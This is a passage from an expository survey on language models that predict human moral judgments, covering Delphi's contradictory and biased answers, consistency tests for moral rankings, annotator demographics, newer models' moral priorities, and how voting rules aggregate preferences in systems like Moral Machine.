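The smaller models can't all be good predictors of the same people, because Llama gives "It's wrong" more than six times as much average probability as Qwen does on the same actions. About 34% of free-form judgments in the Norm Bank's validation set are negative. GPT-4.1 and Gemma come close to that share, but these averages don't measure how often each model was right, since a model could match the share while mispredicting which actions people condemn. GPT-4.1 was also the least affected by the negative sentence.

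Researchers who want to test a current model can request the Norm Bank through a form on the code page for the journal version, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues' *An Empirical Investigation of Machines' Capabilities for Moral Judgment*. The page lists evaluation scripts for the free-form and yes/no tasks but none for comparisons.

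## Where the predictions contradict each other

A model can agree with people on most pairs and still give answers that can't all be right. If it picks action A as worse when A comes first, and action B as worse when B comes first, at least one prediction is wrong, whatever people think. Researchers can find such errors by asking the model related questions, without collecting new votes.

### Four tests of a ranking

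Let P(a, b) be the model's probability that people judge action a worse than action b when a comes first. A sensible ranking of actions should pass four tests:

- **Swapping.** Listing the actions in the opposite order doesn't change the answer, so P(a, b) = 1 − P(b, a).
- **No cycles.** If the model picks a as worse than b, and b as worse than c, it also picks a as worse than c.
- **Paraphrase.** Two descriptions of the same action get the same answers.
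- **Irrelevant detail.** Adding a fact with no moral importance changes nothing.

A model that gives each action its own severity score always passes the first two tests, because it only compares two numbers. But it computes each score from the action's wording, so it could give "not offering to pick up my friend" and "leaving my friend to get home without my help" quite different scores.

A model that reads both actions together, like Delphi in its relative mode, can fail all four tests. The accuracy figures for that mode don't show whether it does.

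The first two tests depend only on logic. For the other two, someone first has to decide which descriptions are equivalent and which details are irrelevant, and people can disagree about that.

### Delphi's contradictory answers

Delphi's best-known contradictions are in its judgments of single actions. It accepted practicing the drums at 12:15 but called it "rude" at 12:30. The verdict should be the same whether both times are around noon or in the middle of the night, so Delphi fails the irrelevant-detail test.

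Delphi also labeled torturing a cat "okay" if others don't see it. Privacy excuses some behavior, such as eating with one's fingers, that is wrong only because it bothers onlookers. Delphi seems to have generalized this exception to torture, which harms the cat whether or not anyone sees it.

Delphi treated an "ugly" bear differently from a "cute" one, which is hard to classify as an error. The bear's looks shouldn't matter morally, but many people care more about attractive animals, so Delphi may have been predicting a real human bias. Asking people about both bears would settle whether it was.

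Delphi labeled genocide "okay" if it creates jobs. Jiang and colleagues give this as an example of a mistake that people rarely make. Creating jobs is a morally relevant benefit, so the error is in how Delphi weighed it against genocide, and a model could make this error while passing all four tests. One likely cause is the training data, since Jiang and colleagues say that such trade-offs between harms and benefits are under-represented in the Norm Bank.

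### Changing a few words

A contrast set, which is a group of slightly edited test items like those in *ProMoral-Bench*, gives a better estimate of how common these errors are than isolated examples do.

In *Some Issues in Predictive Ethics Modeling*, Fitzgerald (2024) made contrast sets from *Moral Stories* (2020), one of Delphi's sources. Each story includes a moral action, an immoral action, and the likely consequence of each. Fitzgerald tested a RoBERTa classifier that takes an action with its context and consequence and labels it moral or immoral.

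| Change to the story | Items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,000 | 99.6% |
| A few words that reverse the correct label | 188 | 51.6% |
| Loaded wording that leaves the label the same | 328 | 71.7% |
| A misleading or irrelevant norm | 333 | 98.2% |

The classifier scored 51.6%, about what guessing would give. A classifier that ignored the changes would have kept its old answers and scored close to zero, so this one responded to about half of them. It did worst when only an object changed, getting 6 of 23 right. In one of these stories, a child gives her classmates candy cigarettes instead of real ones.

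Rewording a scenario in loaded language is closer to a paraphrase test. Some versions state the wrong verdict outright, as in "Sam behaves morally by shooting the man who took his parking space", and accuracy on these was 77.1%. Accuracy was 59.4% on versions that only imply a verdict, but some of these also change the facts. Fitzgerald acknowledges that "throwing away clothes that could have gone to impoverished children" suggests an easy chance to donate them, which "throwing away children's clothes" does not. Changing people's names or genders had no effect.

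These sets are small, and one person wrote the changes and chose the new labels. If Fitzgerald replaced the cigarettes with candy but left a consequence that fits real cigarettes, there was also some reason for the classifier's answer to stay the same. The classifier's results may not apply to Delphi, a much larger model with broader training, which did far better on situations that its own developers wrote by varying simple actions.

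### Order and cycles in newer models

In *Do large language models rank moral values?*, Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026) ran the swapping and cycle tests on five general-purpose models: GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.2, Grok 4.1 Fast and Llama 4 Maverick. They showed each model two one-sentence situations at a time and asked which was morally worse.

The situations came in six blocks, from the most serious to the least. Each block had one situation for each of seven values, such as fairness, loyalty and care for people's or animals' physical well-being. This made 21 pairs per block, and the researchers presented every pair in both orders, which gave 12 sets of 21 answers per model, or 60 sets in all. They read off the probabilities that the model gave to "1" and "2" as the start of its answer instead of asking repeatedly.

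In 36 of the 60 sets, the answers contained no cycle, so they fitted a single ranking. If the 21 answers in a set were random, this would happen only 0.24% of the time. But the model followed its ranking with a probability of at least 90% on every pair in only 8 sets, 6 of which came from GPT-5.2.

The models did much worse on swapping. For each model and block, the researchers compared the results from the two orders, and the ranking or the pattern of cycles differed in 26 of 30 cases. One reversed answer out of 21 is enough to change a ranking, so swapping may have reversed few answers. If it reversed each answer independently with a probability of about 9%, we would expect roughly 26 of the 30 cases to differ.

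Some changes were much larger. In one block, Grok first ranked deliberately running over a squirrel as the worst of the seven acts and sponsoring a bake sale for a husband's rival team as the mildest. With the order swapped, it ranked the bake sale as worse than killing the squirrel.

Grok's second ranking of that block was almost the reverse of its first, which a strong preference for one position could produce. If a model always answered "1", and the seven situations kept the same relative order in every pair, its answers would form a ranking with no cycles. Swapping the positions would reverse that ranking. Passing the cycle test is therefore weak evidence unless the model also passes the swapping test.

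A user can make any model pass the swapping test by presenting each pair of actions in both orders and averaging the probabilities. This cancels a constant preference for one position, but the averages can still contain cycles.

Wasson and colleagues warn against averaging more broadly. When they averaged each model's answers over all blocks and both orders, the averages for four of the five models formed a tidy ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the mildest. For GPT-5.2, DeepSeek and Grok, that ranking matched none of the 12 sets of answers that went into it. The situations may partly explain the ranking, because people had rated the physical harm as more serious than the disloyalty in every block.

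The study could only use models that don't reason step by step, because the researchers needed the probabilities at the very start of the answer. Models that reason first, including the stronger ones released since, may be more consistent.

### Wording and mood

Wording matters for single judgments too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen, 2026) reports 129,156 judgments that four models made about dilemmas from "Am I the Asshole?", the forum behind Scruples. The study varied how each story was told but kept the moral conflict the same. In 37.9% of the dilemmas, the verdict stayed the same after superficial changes but flipped when the point of view changed. The flips were concentrated in morally ambiguous cases. Point of view may be somewhat relevant, though, because a reader can reasonably be wary of someone's account of their own quarrel.

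A model's judgments can also change for reasons unrelated to the case. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that inducing an emotion could reverse up to 20% of a model's yes-or-no judgments. Models judged actions more acceptable with positive emotions and less acceptable with negative ones. The effect was smaller in more capable models. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* found that unrelated sentences shifted judgments in the same direction, in tests that included choices between two actions. Models were more likely to choose the action that helps others when the sentences were positive, and less likely when they were negative.

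Psychologists have found that mood and circumstance have similar effects on people's moral judgments. A model trained on human judgments may therefore reproduce an inconsistency already present in them.

### When majorities form a cycle

Votes can contain a contradiction even when every voter is perfectly consistent. Suppose three people rank three actions.

| Voter | Worst | Middle | Mildest |
|---|---|---|---|
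| 1 | A | B | C |
| 2 | B | C | A |
| 3 | C | A | B |

Voters 1 and 3 find A worse than B, voters 1 and 2 find B worse than C, and voters 2 and 3 find C worse than A. These two-to-one majorities form a cycle, known as Condorcet's paradox.

No severity score can represent these majorities, because A would have to score higher than B, B higher than C, and C higher than A. A scoring model does best by giving all three actions the same score, which predicts 50% for every pair and yields a cross-entropy of 0.693. A model that processes both actions together could correctly predict two thirds for each pair and get 0.637, but those correct predictions would make it fail the cycle test.

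If a robot used such predictions to choose among the three actions, its choice would depend on which two it compared first. If it started with A and B, it would reject A, then reject B in favor of C. If it started with B and C, it would reject B, then reject C in favor of A.

If all six possible rankings of three actions are equally common, three voters produce a majority cycle about 5.6% of the time, and a very large group about 8.8%. Real people agree more than that, so cycles are probably rarer. The Dilemmas dataset can't be used to measure how often they happen, because it never includes all three pairs from a set of three actions.

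There is, however, a limit to how strong a cycle among consistent voters can be. If everyone follows a ranking of their own, the vote shares must satisfy

P(a, b) + P(b, c) − P(a, c) ≤ 1

In the example, the left side is exactly 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. If a model instead predicted 80% majorities all the way around the cycle, the left side would be 1.4. No group of consistent people could vote that way, so the prediction points to an error in the model or to inconsistency in individual people's judgments.

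Wasson and colleagues used a stricter version of this test that checks all seven situations at once. Only 13 of the 60 sets of probabilities from the models passed. The other 47 therefore can't be the vote shares of any population whose members each rank the seven situations consistently. However, the researchers had asked the models to choose the worse situation, not to predict a vote.

### Asking the same people again

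Individual people aren't perfectly consistent either. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. Participants answered 60 such questions per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Every session included the same six pairs, with the patients and their features rearranged to make the pairs harder to recognize.

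In the larger of two studies, 52 people answered enough questions to be counted. They made their own usual choice at least 99% of the time on three easy pairs, but 86% to 88% of the time on three controversial ones. At that rate, a person who saw the same controversial pair twice would give different answers about one time in five. Only 5 of the 52 people never changed an answer.

People took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain these departures. Boerstler and colleagues also used each person's answers to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as age-related benefit or time on the waiting list. People wavered more when these weights gave the two patients similar scores.

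The researchers then fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often each person's models agreed across all possible pairs of patients. The models agreed on about 80% to 83% of pairs. But models fitted to a simulated person who always followed the same rules agreed on only about 89%. More than half of the apparent change in people's priorities could therefore come from having only 60 answers per session.

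The kidney question is about who should receive a benefit, so the figures may not be exactly the same for questions about wrongdoing. They are consistent with results for sacrificial dilemmas, which are about whether to sacrifice a few people to save more. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) found that 8% to 20% of participants changed their answer to such dilemmas.

Each Dilemmas annotator apparently judged a given pair only once, so a three-to-two split could come from five people with firm opposing views or from five people who might each answer differently if asked again. A split vote is therefore weaker evidence of lasting moral disagreement than it appears. Such inconsistency doesn't lower the best possible score any further, because Scruples estimated that score from votes that already included it.

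People can waver in their answers and still have consistent priorities. In *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, Regenwetter, Currie and colleagues (2025) tested 28 people for cycles, and everyone's answers were compatible with a single ranking plus some random variation. A model that allowed almost no errors fitted badly. By this standard, people did better than the language models, which had cycles in 40% of their sets. The comparison somewhat favors people, because researchers have to allow for chance when they estimate a person's probabilities, while the language models' exact probabilities had to fit without any margin.

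People can also rank two actions one way when they rate them and the opposite way when they compare them. Landy, Lemli and colleagues found such reversals across six studies with 719 participants (*Moral preference reversals*, 2024). Delphi learned single judgments and comparisons from different datasets, so its answers in the two modes could contradict each other even if it predicted both kinds of human answer perfectly.

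*Fallible but improvable* (2026) reports that people judge morally equivalent cases more consistently the second time. Datasets of first answers would miss this improvement, and so would models trained on them.

### Using contradictions to correct Delphi

Contradictory answers can be useful, because they reveal that something is wrong. Jiang and colleagues built a system called DelphiHYBRID that collects many related judgments about an event and looks for the most consistent set. It works in four steps:

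1. GPT-3 writes paraphrases of the event, and a program splits the event into parts at words such as "if" and "for".
2. Delphi judges the event, its parts and its paraphrases. Another language model, COMET, infers likely causes and effects, and a program searches these for words related to ten moral rules from the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". The rules then produce verdicts of their own.
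3. The program draws a graph in which each verdict (positive, neutral or negative) is a point, and a line joins any two verdicts that conflict.
4. A solver decides which verdicts to keep, and the majority of these becomes the final answer.

The solver maximizes

Σ wᵢxᵢ + Σ xᵢⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the solver keeps verdict i and 0 if it drops it. For each conflicting pair, xᵢⱼ can be 1 only if the solver drops at least one of the two verdicts. The weight wᵢ is 3 for Delphi's verdicts on the event and its paraphrases, and 1 for its verdicts on the parts and for the rules. Dropping a verdict lowers the total by its weight and raises it by one for each conflict with a remaining verdict. Dropping a verdict with a weight of 3 therefore improves the total only if it conflicts with more than three remaining verdicts.

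Delphi labels "mass genocide for greater good" neutral, but it labels both paraphrases, "mass genocide in order to achieve a greater good" and "mass genocide in the name of the greater good", negative. It also labels "mass genocide" negative and "achieve a greater good" positive. The rules add six negative verdicts: two for killing, two for impartiality and two for the overall moral tone of the event. Nine of the eleven verdicts are negative, so the final answer is negative whether or not the solver drops the neutral one. The two paraphrases alone would have been enough to correct Delphi here.

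Jiang and colleagues tested the system on morally charged user queries from Delphi's public demo that were difficult for Delphi. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points on those queries but fell by 2.0 points on a sample from the Norm Bank. If Delphi's accuracy on that sample was close to the 93.5% it reached on similar items, errors there rose by almost a third. That may be acceptable in a system that has to avoid endorsing atrocities, but it is a serious drawback in one that mostly handles everyday manners.

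Consistent verdicts can also be wrong. If Delphi makes the same mistake on an event and all its paraphrases, those verdicts agree with one another, so the solver is less likely to drop them.

DelphiHYBRID handles only single judgments, but a similar method could work for comparisons. A program could run the model on every pair of actions in both orders, then choose the ranking that contradicts the fewest predictions. For seven actions, it would need to check only 5,040 rankings.

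## Whose judgments the models reproduce, and which groups they disfavor

Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that most of the judgments in the Norm Bank come from educated, white crowdworkers in the United States. Even if Delphi's answers are consistent, they may therefore fit those workers' moral priorities better than other people's. They may also be unfair to groups that few of the workers belong to.

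### Who the annotators were

Three of Delphi's five sources describe their annotators, and Jiang and colleagues reprint the figures.

| | Social Chemistry | Social Bias Frames | Moral Stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 89% | 82% | 77% |
| Black | 7% | 4% | 6% |
| Women | 55% | 55% | 49% |
| Age | 66% under 40 | average 36 | 56% under 40 |
| At least some college | 80% | – | 89% |
| Ties to the US | 94% there for 10 years or more | – | 98.5% live there |

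The Social Chemistry figures matter most because that dataset supplies the bulk of the Norm Bank. Only 137 people worked on it. If they wrote all of its 292,000 rules of thumb, they averaged more than 2,000 each, so a few prolific workers could have strongly influenced which actions Delphi labels rude.

Neither Scruples nor ETHICS reports who annotated its comparisons. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (Fraser, Kiritchenko and Balkır, 2022) partly fills this gap with earlier research on Mechanical Turk. US workers on the platform tend to be younger and better educated than the US population, to have lower incomes, and to be more often white and more often liberal. The Scruples annotators were probably similar, although the vetting may have changed the mix. They also ranked only actions that Reddit users, mostly young men, had chosen to write about.

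An unrepresentative group of annotators does harm mainly on pairs that different groups would rank differently, such as those about how much adult children owe their parents, and little on pairs that nearly everyone would rank the same way.

### What happened when the public tried Delphi

The Allen Institute for AI (AI2) released Delphi as an online demo on October 14, 2021, and reported millions of inputs within the first few weeks (AI2, 2021). Users soon began posting offensive answers from Delphi. According to a report by The Verge in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of problems with AI systems, Delphi labeled America "good", Somalia "dangerous", and a white supremacist slogan "good". When a user entered "a white man walking towards you at night", Delphi answered "It's okay", but its answer about a black man was racist, according to a Futurism report in the same database.

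Some of Delphi's worst answers came from its relative mode, which compares two statements. Delphi ranked being straight as "more morally acceptable" than being gay, an answer The Verge traces to this mode. Dazed's *An ethical AI trained on human morals has turned racist* mentions that Delphi also ranked being a white man above being a Black woman. That answer almost certainly came from the relative mode too, since the wording is the same and Delphi's other modes don't rank anything. Fraser and colleagues note that the developers removed the relative mode from the demo soon after the release.

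Because the relative mode always picks one of the two inputs, either answer insults someone when the inputs are being straight and being gay. In the free-form task, Delphi could have answered "it's okay" to both. A model that displayed a probability could have shown a near tie with a figure close to 50%.

These reports can't show how common the problem was, because users shared the most shocking answers out of millions. A systematic test would be easy to run. For example, researchers could take the 213 identities that Jiang and colleagues used in their own study of bias, enter each of the 22,578 possible pairs in both orders, and check which groups Delphi ranks lower more often than chance would explain.

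In an article for the Carnegie Council, the philosophers Colin Allen and Brett Karlan recount that Delphi's developers responded within days by adding a disclaimer, and later added terms of use with three boxes to check. By version 1.0.4, some of the most laughable answers had disappeared. Allen and Karlan worry that ordinary users, who don't go looking for flaws, might still treat Delphi as a moral authority.

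Software changes can also move a model from one side of a dispute to the other. An early version answered "It's murder" to "Aborting a baby", and version 1.0.4 answered "It's acceptable". Fraser and colleagues cite a 2021 poll in which 59% of Americans wanted abortion legal in all or most cases and 39% wanted it illegal in all or most. Either answer conflicts with the views of a large part of the public.

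Allen and Karlan also found signs of a bias toward the rich. Delphi called it "reasonable" to spend $15 on Christmas presents for one's children, "okay" to spend $15,000 or $15 million, and "wasteful" only at $15 billion. But Delphi handles numbers badly in general, as its answers about drumming at different times of day show, and its training data probably contain few judgments about presents worth millions. Asking people about the same amounts would show whether Delphi is more lenient than they are.

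Dazed reports that Delphi also called being poor "bad". The word is ambiguous, since people can call poverty bad because it is a misfortune, without blaming the poor.

### Testing Delphi on human rights

Jiang and colleagues measured bias more systematically with the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They turned its articles into 38 sentence templates, such as one stating that a group has the right to equal pay. They filled in each template with each of 213 identities from 12 categories, including women, homeless people and people from North Korea, to produce 8,094 statements.

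Delphi had to agree or disagree with each statement. The researchers assumed that every group has every right, so the expected answer was to agree, except for seven templates that describe violations, such as being held in slavery, where it was to disagree. They counted each unexpected answer as evidence of bias. They then repeated the test with "should" in every statement, as in "poor people should have the right to own property".

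The table converts the published error rates into numbers of statements. It includes Delphi+, a version that the researchers retrained to reduce bias.

| Category | Statements | Delphi errors | With "should" | Delphi+ errors | With "should" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socioeconomic status | 494 | 30 | 6 | 10 | 5 |
| Continent of origin | 304 | 9 | 0 | 7 | 0 |
| Country of origin | 2,546 | 46 | 4 | 28 | 2 |
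| Politics | 190 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Nationality | 722 | 7 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Race and ethnicity | 798 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Disability | 1,026 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Religion | 456 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Appearance | 494 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Gender, sexual orientation, personality | 1,064 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 8,094 | 105 | 15 | 55 | 11 |

Delphi's overall error rate was 1.30%. The rate was highest for socioeconomic groups, at 6.07%, and those most affected included wealthy, rich and upper-class people as well as poor, homeless and lower-class people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that writers often leave privilege unmentioned unless they want to call it out, which could explain why Delphi learned negative associations with it.

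The error rate fell to 0.19% with "should", likely because "have the right" can be read as a factual claim. Someone who rejects the statement that people from North Korea have the right to leave their country may be well informed rather than prejudiced, since their government denies them that moral right. The templates about violations are even more clearly factual. The expected answer to "homeless people are subjected to cruel, inhuman, or degrading treatment" is to disagree, although many homeless people are treated cruelly.

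Adding "should" removes this ambiguity, so most of the 105 errors may not have reflected prejudice. The 15 that remained are harder to attribute to ambiguity, and some of them concerned homeless people and people from North Korea.

However, the "should" version is also an easier test. The expected answer is always to agree, so a program that agreed with every statement would make no errors. In the original version, the same program would get all seven violation templates wrong, an error rate of 18%.

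The test can also miss serious bias. Delphi made no errors on gender or sexual orientation, yet the public demo ranked being straight above being gay. A model can mark the statement that everyone has the right to marry as correct and still rate the same conduct differently depending on who does it. Researchers could detect this by changing only the person in the sentence, as the user did with the white man and the black man. The test can overstate bias too, since Jiang and colleagues couldn't separate prejudice from failures to understand a sentence.

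### Retraining Delphi on the public's questions

Jiang and colleagues selected 78,131 questions from the demo to retrain Delphi, including about 13,000 on gender, 16,000 on race and 30,000 on other identities. At least three annotators checked Delphi's answer to each question and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. When annotators disagreed, the researchers kept the different answers, not just the majority's. They trained Delphi+ on these answers and the Norm Bank.

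Delphi+ erred on 0.68% of the original human-rights statements, about half Delphi's rate. Its accuracy on the Norm Bank stayed the same. On the "should" statements, the error rate fell only from 0.19% to 0.14%, a difference of four statements that could easily be due to chance. The retraining therefore mainly changed answers to the original wording, which is ambiguous. Delphi+ may be less prejudiced, or it may have learned to treat "have the right" as a moral principle rather than a description.

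The percentages for single categories need similar caution. The error rate for religion doubled from 0.22% to 0.44% because Delphi+ got two statements wrong instead of one.

The new verdicts also came from crowdworkers. The researchers chose the topics, but the workers decided which answers were wrong, so the retraining could correct only the prejudices that most workers rejected. The workers saw Delphi's answer before giving their own, which may have made them more likely to accept it.

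### Delphi's moral priorities

Besides its annotators' biases against particular groups, a model can reproduce their views about which kinds of wrongdoing matter most. Fraser and colleagues tested this by giving version 1.0.4 of Delphi three questionnaires that psychologists use to study people's moral beliefs.

They used single judgments because a comparison can hide a difference in moral principles. Delphi ranks running over one person to save four as more acceptable than running over four to save one. Someone who cares only about the outcome and someone who thinks killing is always wrong would both agree, but only the first would find it acceptable to run over the one person.

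| Questionnaire | What it measures | Delphi's result |
|---|---|---|
| Community, Autonomy and Divinity Scale | Whether people base morality on personal rights, duties to a community, or religion | Autonomy highest, then divinity, then community |
| Moral Foundations Questionnaire | The importance of care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity | Care and fairness highest, loyalty lowest |
| Oxford Utilitarianism Scale | Equal concern for everyone's welfare, and willingness to harm some people for the greater good | Full agreement with equal concern, none with harming people |

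Delphi can only label a statement good, bad or neutral, whereas people answer these questionnaires on a scale. So Fraser and colleagues wrote ten versions of most items, such as "An action can never be wrong if it is a religious tradition" and "Whether an action is a religious tradition is relevant to moral judgment." Delphi got one point for each answer expected of someone who held the value, and half a point for each neutral answer.

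Earlier studies had found similar priorities among liberal, highly educated and younger Americans. Fraser and colleagues conclude that Delphi's morality resembles that of the people who annotated its training data.

The evidence for this is suggestive but mixed, and Delphi's answers depended heavily on wording. On two items that both measure the importance of religion, it scored 3.5 out of 10 when asked whether being a religious tradition makes an action right, but 10 out of 10 when asked whether agreeing with the scriptures does.

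Delphi's verdicts on concrete cases also fit the conclusion less well. People who base morality on harm and personal rights usually don't condemn a family for cooking and eating its dog after a car has killed it, but Delphi judged this and four similar cases wrong. It also judged 11 of 16 harmless breaches of convention wrong, including putting ketchup all over a chicken Caesar salad. Its rejection of harming some people for the greater good was inconsistent, since it accepted diverting a runaway streetcar so that it would kill one worker instead of five.

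Fraser and colleagues tested the updated version, which had changed its answer on abortion, so some of the liberal slant could have come from the developers' corrections rather than from the original annotators. Running the questionnaires on the first version would have helped separate the two.

### Customs outside the United States

The three questionnaires come from Western research, so they are a poor test of how Delphi handles customs elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues list several errors Delphi made about non-Western customs. It called eating with the left hand in India or Sri Lanka "normal", although many people there consider it unclean and offensive. It did better on greeting someone with a kiss on the cheek, which it called "normal" in France and "rude" in Vietnam, but it called the same greeting "okay" in Qatar, which the researchers count as a mistake.

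Delphi seems to have learned something about other cultures from the general text it was pretrained on. Where it lacks that knowledge, it applies American customs. A robot that relied on such a model in an Indian household might avoid interrupting a conversation but offend people by serving food with its left hand. Accuracy scores wouldn't reveal the problem, because the test items are mostly American too.

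### Whether newer models have the same slant

Most current chatbots learn from far more varied text than Delphi did, but their moral priorities seem to lean the same way. In *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) tested 21 models from six companies, including GPT-4.5, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model rated 116 short scenarios from 0 ("not at all wrong") to 4 ("extremely wrong"), and Kirgis compared these ratings with people's ratings from an earlier US survey.

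On average, the models rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more serious than people did. They rated violations of loyalty, authority and sanctity as less serious, and the gap was largest for loyalty. OpenAI's models rated disloyalty especially low. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average than the smaller ones.

Newer models, however, seem much better than Delphi at separating odd behavior from wrongdoing. The scenarios included breaches of social norms from the same collection that Fraser and colleagues had used, and most of the models rated these breaches close to zero.

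The slant could change which action a model picks as worse. One scenario describes a student who copies a classmate's answers on an exam, and another describes an employee who jokes with competitors about how badly his company did. If people found these two equally wrong, a model that judges cheating more harshly than they do, and disloyalty less harshly, would usually pick the cheating as worse. The effect would be strongest on pairs that people judge almost equally wrong, where a small shift is enough to reverse the order.

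The size of the slant is uncertain because Kirgis relies on a single human sample. Kirgis describes it as nationally representative, but Fraser and colleagues report that 330 people aged 18 to 40 rated the same collection of scenarios. If the second description is right, the sample leaves out older Americans, who tend to consider a wider range of concerns morally important, including loyalty and authority. The models would then be even further from the whole population on those concerns than Kirgis reports.

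The cause is also unclear. The ratings cluster by company, which suggests that each developer's fine-tuning plays a part, but Kirgis couldn't test this. Loyalty may also be rated low because it often conflicts with honesty, which developers train their models to value.

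## How predicted judgments are used to choose actions

To choose an action, a machine needs more than a prediction of which of two actions people judge morally worse. It may have more than two options, the people whose judgments it learned from may disagree, and each option may involve more than one wrong. Researchers have worked on these problems in simulated car crashes, kidney allocation, story writing and text games.

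### A model for every voter

The self-driving car system of Noothigattu and colleagues starts with individual voters rather than pooled votes. It works in four steps:

1. Visitors to Moral Machine see a car with failed brakes and choose which of two groups it should sacrifice.
2. A program learns a model of each visitor's preferences from that visitor's answers.
3. The program averages the 1.3 million models into one.
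4. When a car faces a set of options, it applies a voting rule to the rankings that the average model predicts.

The system describes each option by 23 numbers. They record whether the victims are passengers or pedestrians, whether they are crossing legally, how many of each of 20 kinds of character would die (from girls to dogs), and the total number of victims. A voter's model has a weight for each number. If x is the list of numbers for an option and β is the voter's list of weights, the option's value to that voter is β·x, which means multiplying each number by its weight and adding up the results. The chance that the voter prefers option x to option z is

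P(x preferred to z) = Φ(β·x − β·z)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve from Thurstone's model. The program chooses the weights that make the voter's actual answers most probable. To combine the voters, it averages their weights.

Once the voters' models have been averaged, the choice of voting rule hardly matters. Different voting rules often pick different winners, but Noothigattu and colleagues prove that all the common ones accept the option with the highest value in the average model as a winner. If x has a higher value than z, any ranking with x above z is at least as probable as the same ranking with the two swapped, so no reasonable rule will choose z over x. The car therefore only has to compute one number per option and take the largest, which it can do in a split second. The average model also never produces a majority cycle, even if the real voters' majorities do.

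The researchers tested learning and averaging separately. To test learning, they simulated voters with known weights and checked how often the learned and true weights led to the same choice among five options. To test averaging, they checked how often the average model's choice matched the result of a vote among the individual models.

| Step and data | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Learning, 10 features, 30 comparisons per simulated voter | 84.3% |
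| Learning, 10 features, 100 comparisons | 92.4% |
| Learning, 20 features, 30 comparisons | 74.6% |
| Learning, 20 features, 100 comparisons | 88.2% |
| Averaging, simulated voters | up to 93.9% |
| Averaging, Moral Machine voters, 2 options | 98.2% |
| Averaging, Moral Machine voters, 10 options | 95.1% |

The 98.2% figure means that averaging the voter models loses little, but it doesn't measure how well those models match the voters. Noothigattu and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't check the system's choices against those of the 1.3 million real voters, because nobody knows what those voters would collectively choose in a new case. The researchers also don't report testing the individual models on answers held back from training.

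The models of individual voters are probably poor, because the average voter made about 14 comparisons, fewer than the number of weights, so many different sets of weights fit the same answers. Some of the errors cancel when the program averages over many people. In the simulations, increasing the number of voters from 20 to 40 raised accuracy from 84.3% to 89.3%, and Moral Machine had over a million voters. Noothigattu and colleagues point to later work that improved predictions by assuming that all voters' weights come from a common distribution, so other people's answers help fit each voter's model. In a related system for distributing donated food, many participants made as many as 100 comparisons, and their models predicted their choices with roughly 90% accuracy.

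The choice of features is also open to two objections that averaging more voters' judgments can't address. Moral Machine records the victims' gender and profession, which many people think should not affect who dies. It also leaves out how likely each person is to die and how badly survivors would be hurt, which a real car's software would need to account for.

### What averaging does to minorities

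Averaging is more troubling when voters disagree. In *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023) analyzed a simplified population of two groups, each with uniform preferences, and calculated how often the minority gets its way on pairs that the two groups rank differently.

Each group's weights can be drawn as an arrow, and only the arrow's direction affects which option the group prefers. Two groups agree about every pair if their arrows point the same way, about half of all pairs if the arrows are 90 degrees apart, and about none if they are 180 degrees apart. The average arrow lies between the two groups' arrows. Using it gives the minority its preferred option in a share of the disputed pairs equal to the angle between the average arrow and the majority's, divided by the angle between the two groups' arrows. For a minority of 30%, this gives the following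 results.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs in dispute | Disputes the minority wins |
|---|---|---|
| 60° | 33% | 28% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% |
| 150° | 83% | 13% |

The minority always wins less than its 30% share, and it wins least when the groups disagree most. When the two groups' arrows point in nearly opposite directions, they mostly cancel, and what remains points almost the same way as the majority's arrow.

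The minority does even worse if people misreport their preferences to gain influence. Feffer and colleagues prove that if the minority exaggerates its views to pull the average toward them, the majority can always exaggerate in the other direction and return the average to exactly where the majority wants it. The majority therefore wins every dispute in any stable outcome, meaning one where neither group could gain by changing its report. If the groups are similar in size and almost directly opposed, there is no stable outcome. Visitors to a website had little reason to vote strategically, but people might have reason to if their answers would control real cars.

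The analysis gives every group's weight vector the same length. In the original system the lengths vary, because voters who answer more consistently get larger weights. Averaging the vectors therefore gives those voters more influence, whatever their views.

Taking the median of each weight instead of the mean would remove the incentive to exaggerate. But with two uniform groups, the median is the majority's weight, so the majority would win every dispute even if everyone was honest. Choosing one voter at random and following their preferences would give each group influence in proportion to its size and give no one a reason to lie. But economists have objected that this leaves too much to chance, and few people would want a stranger's views to decide who dies in a crash.

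### Giving minorities a share of the decisions

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2024) describes voting rules meant to give minorities a fair share of a series of decisions. If 51% of voters always agree with one another, they get every decision under majority vote but only about 51% of them under a proportional rule.

Proportional Approval Voting gives each voter one point for the first decision they approve of, half a point for the second, a third of a point for the third, and so on. It then picks the series of decisions with the most points. Suppose 70 voters always want one thing, 30 always want another, and there are ten decisions. The best series gives seven decisions to the larger group and three to the smaller one. Giving the larger group an eighth decision would add 70/8, or 8.75 points, but taking the third away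 from the smaller group would lose 30/3, or 10 points.

This rule requires a list of all the decisions in advance, which a car can't have. Chandak and colleagues prove that another rule, Sequential Phragmén, gives a somewhat weaker guarantee but can make each decision as it comes up. Unlike an ordinary vote, it requires a record of who got their way in earlier decisions.

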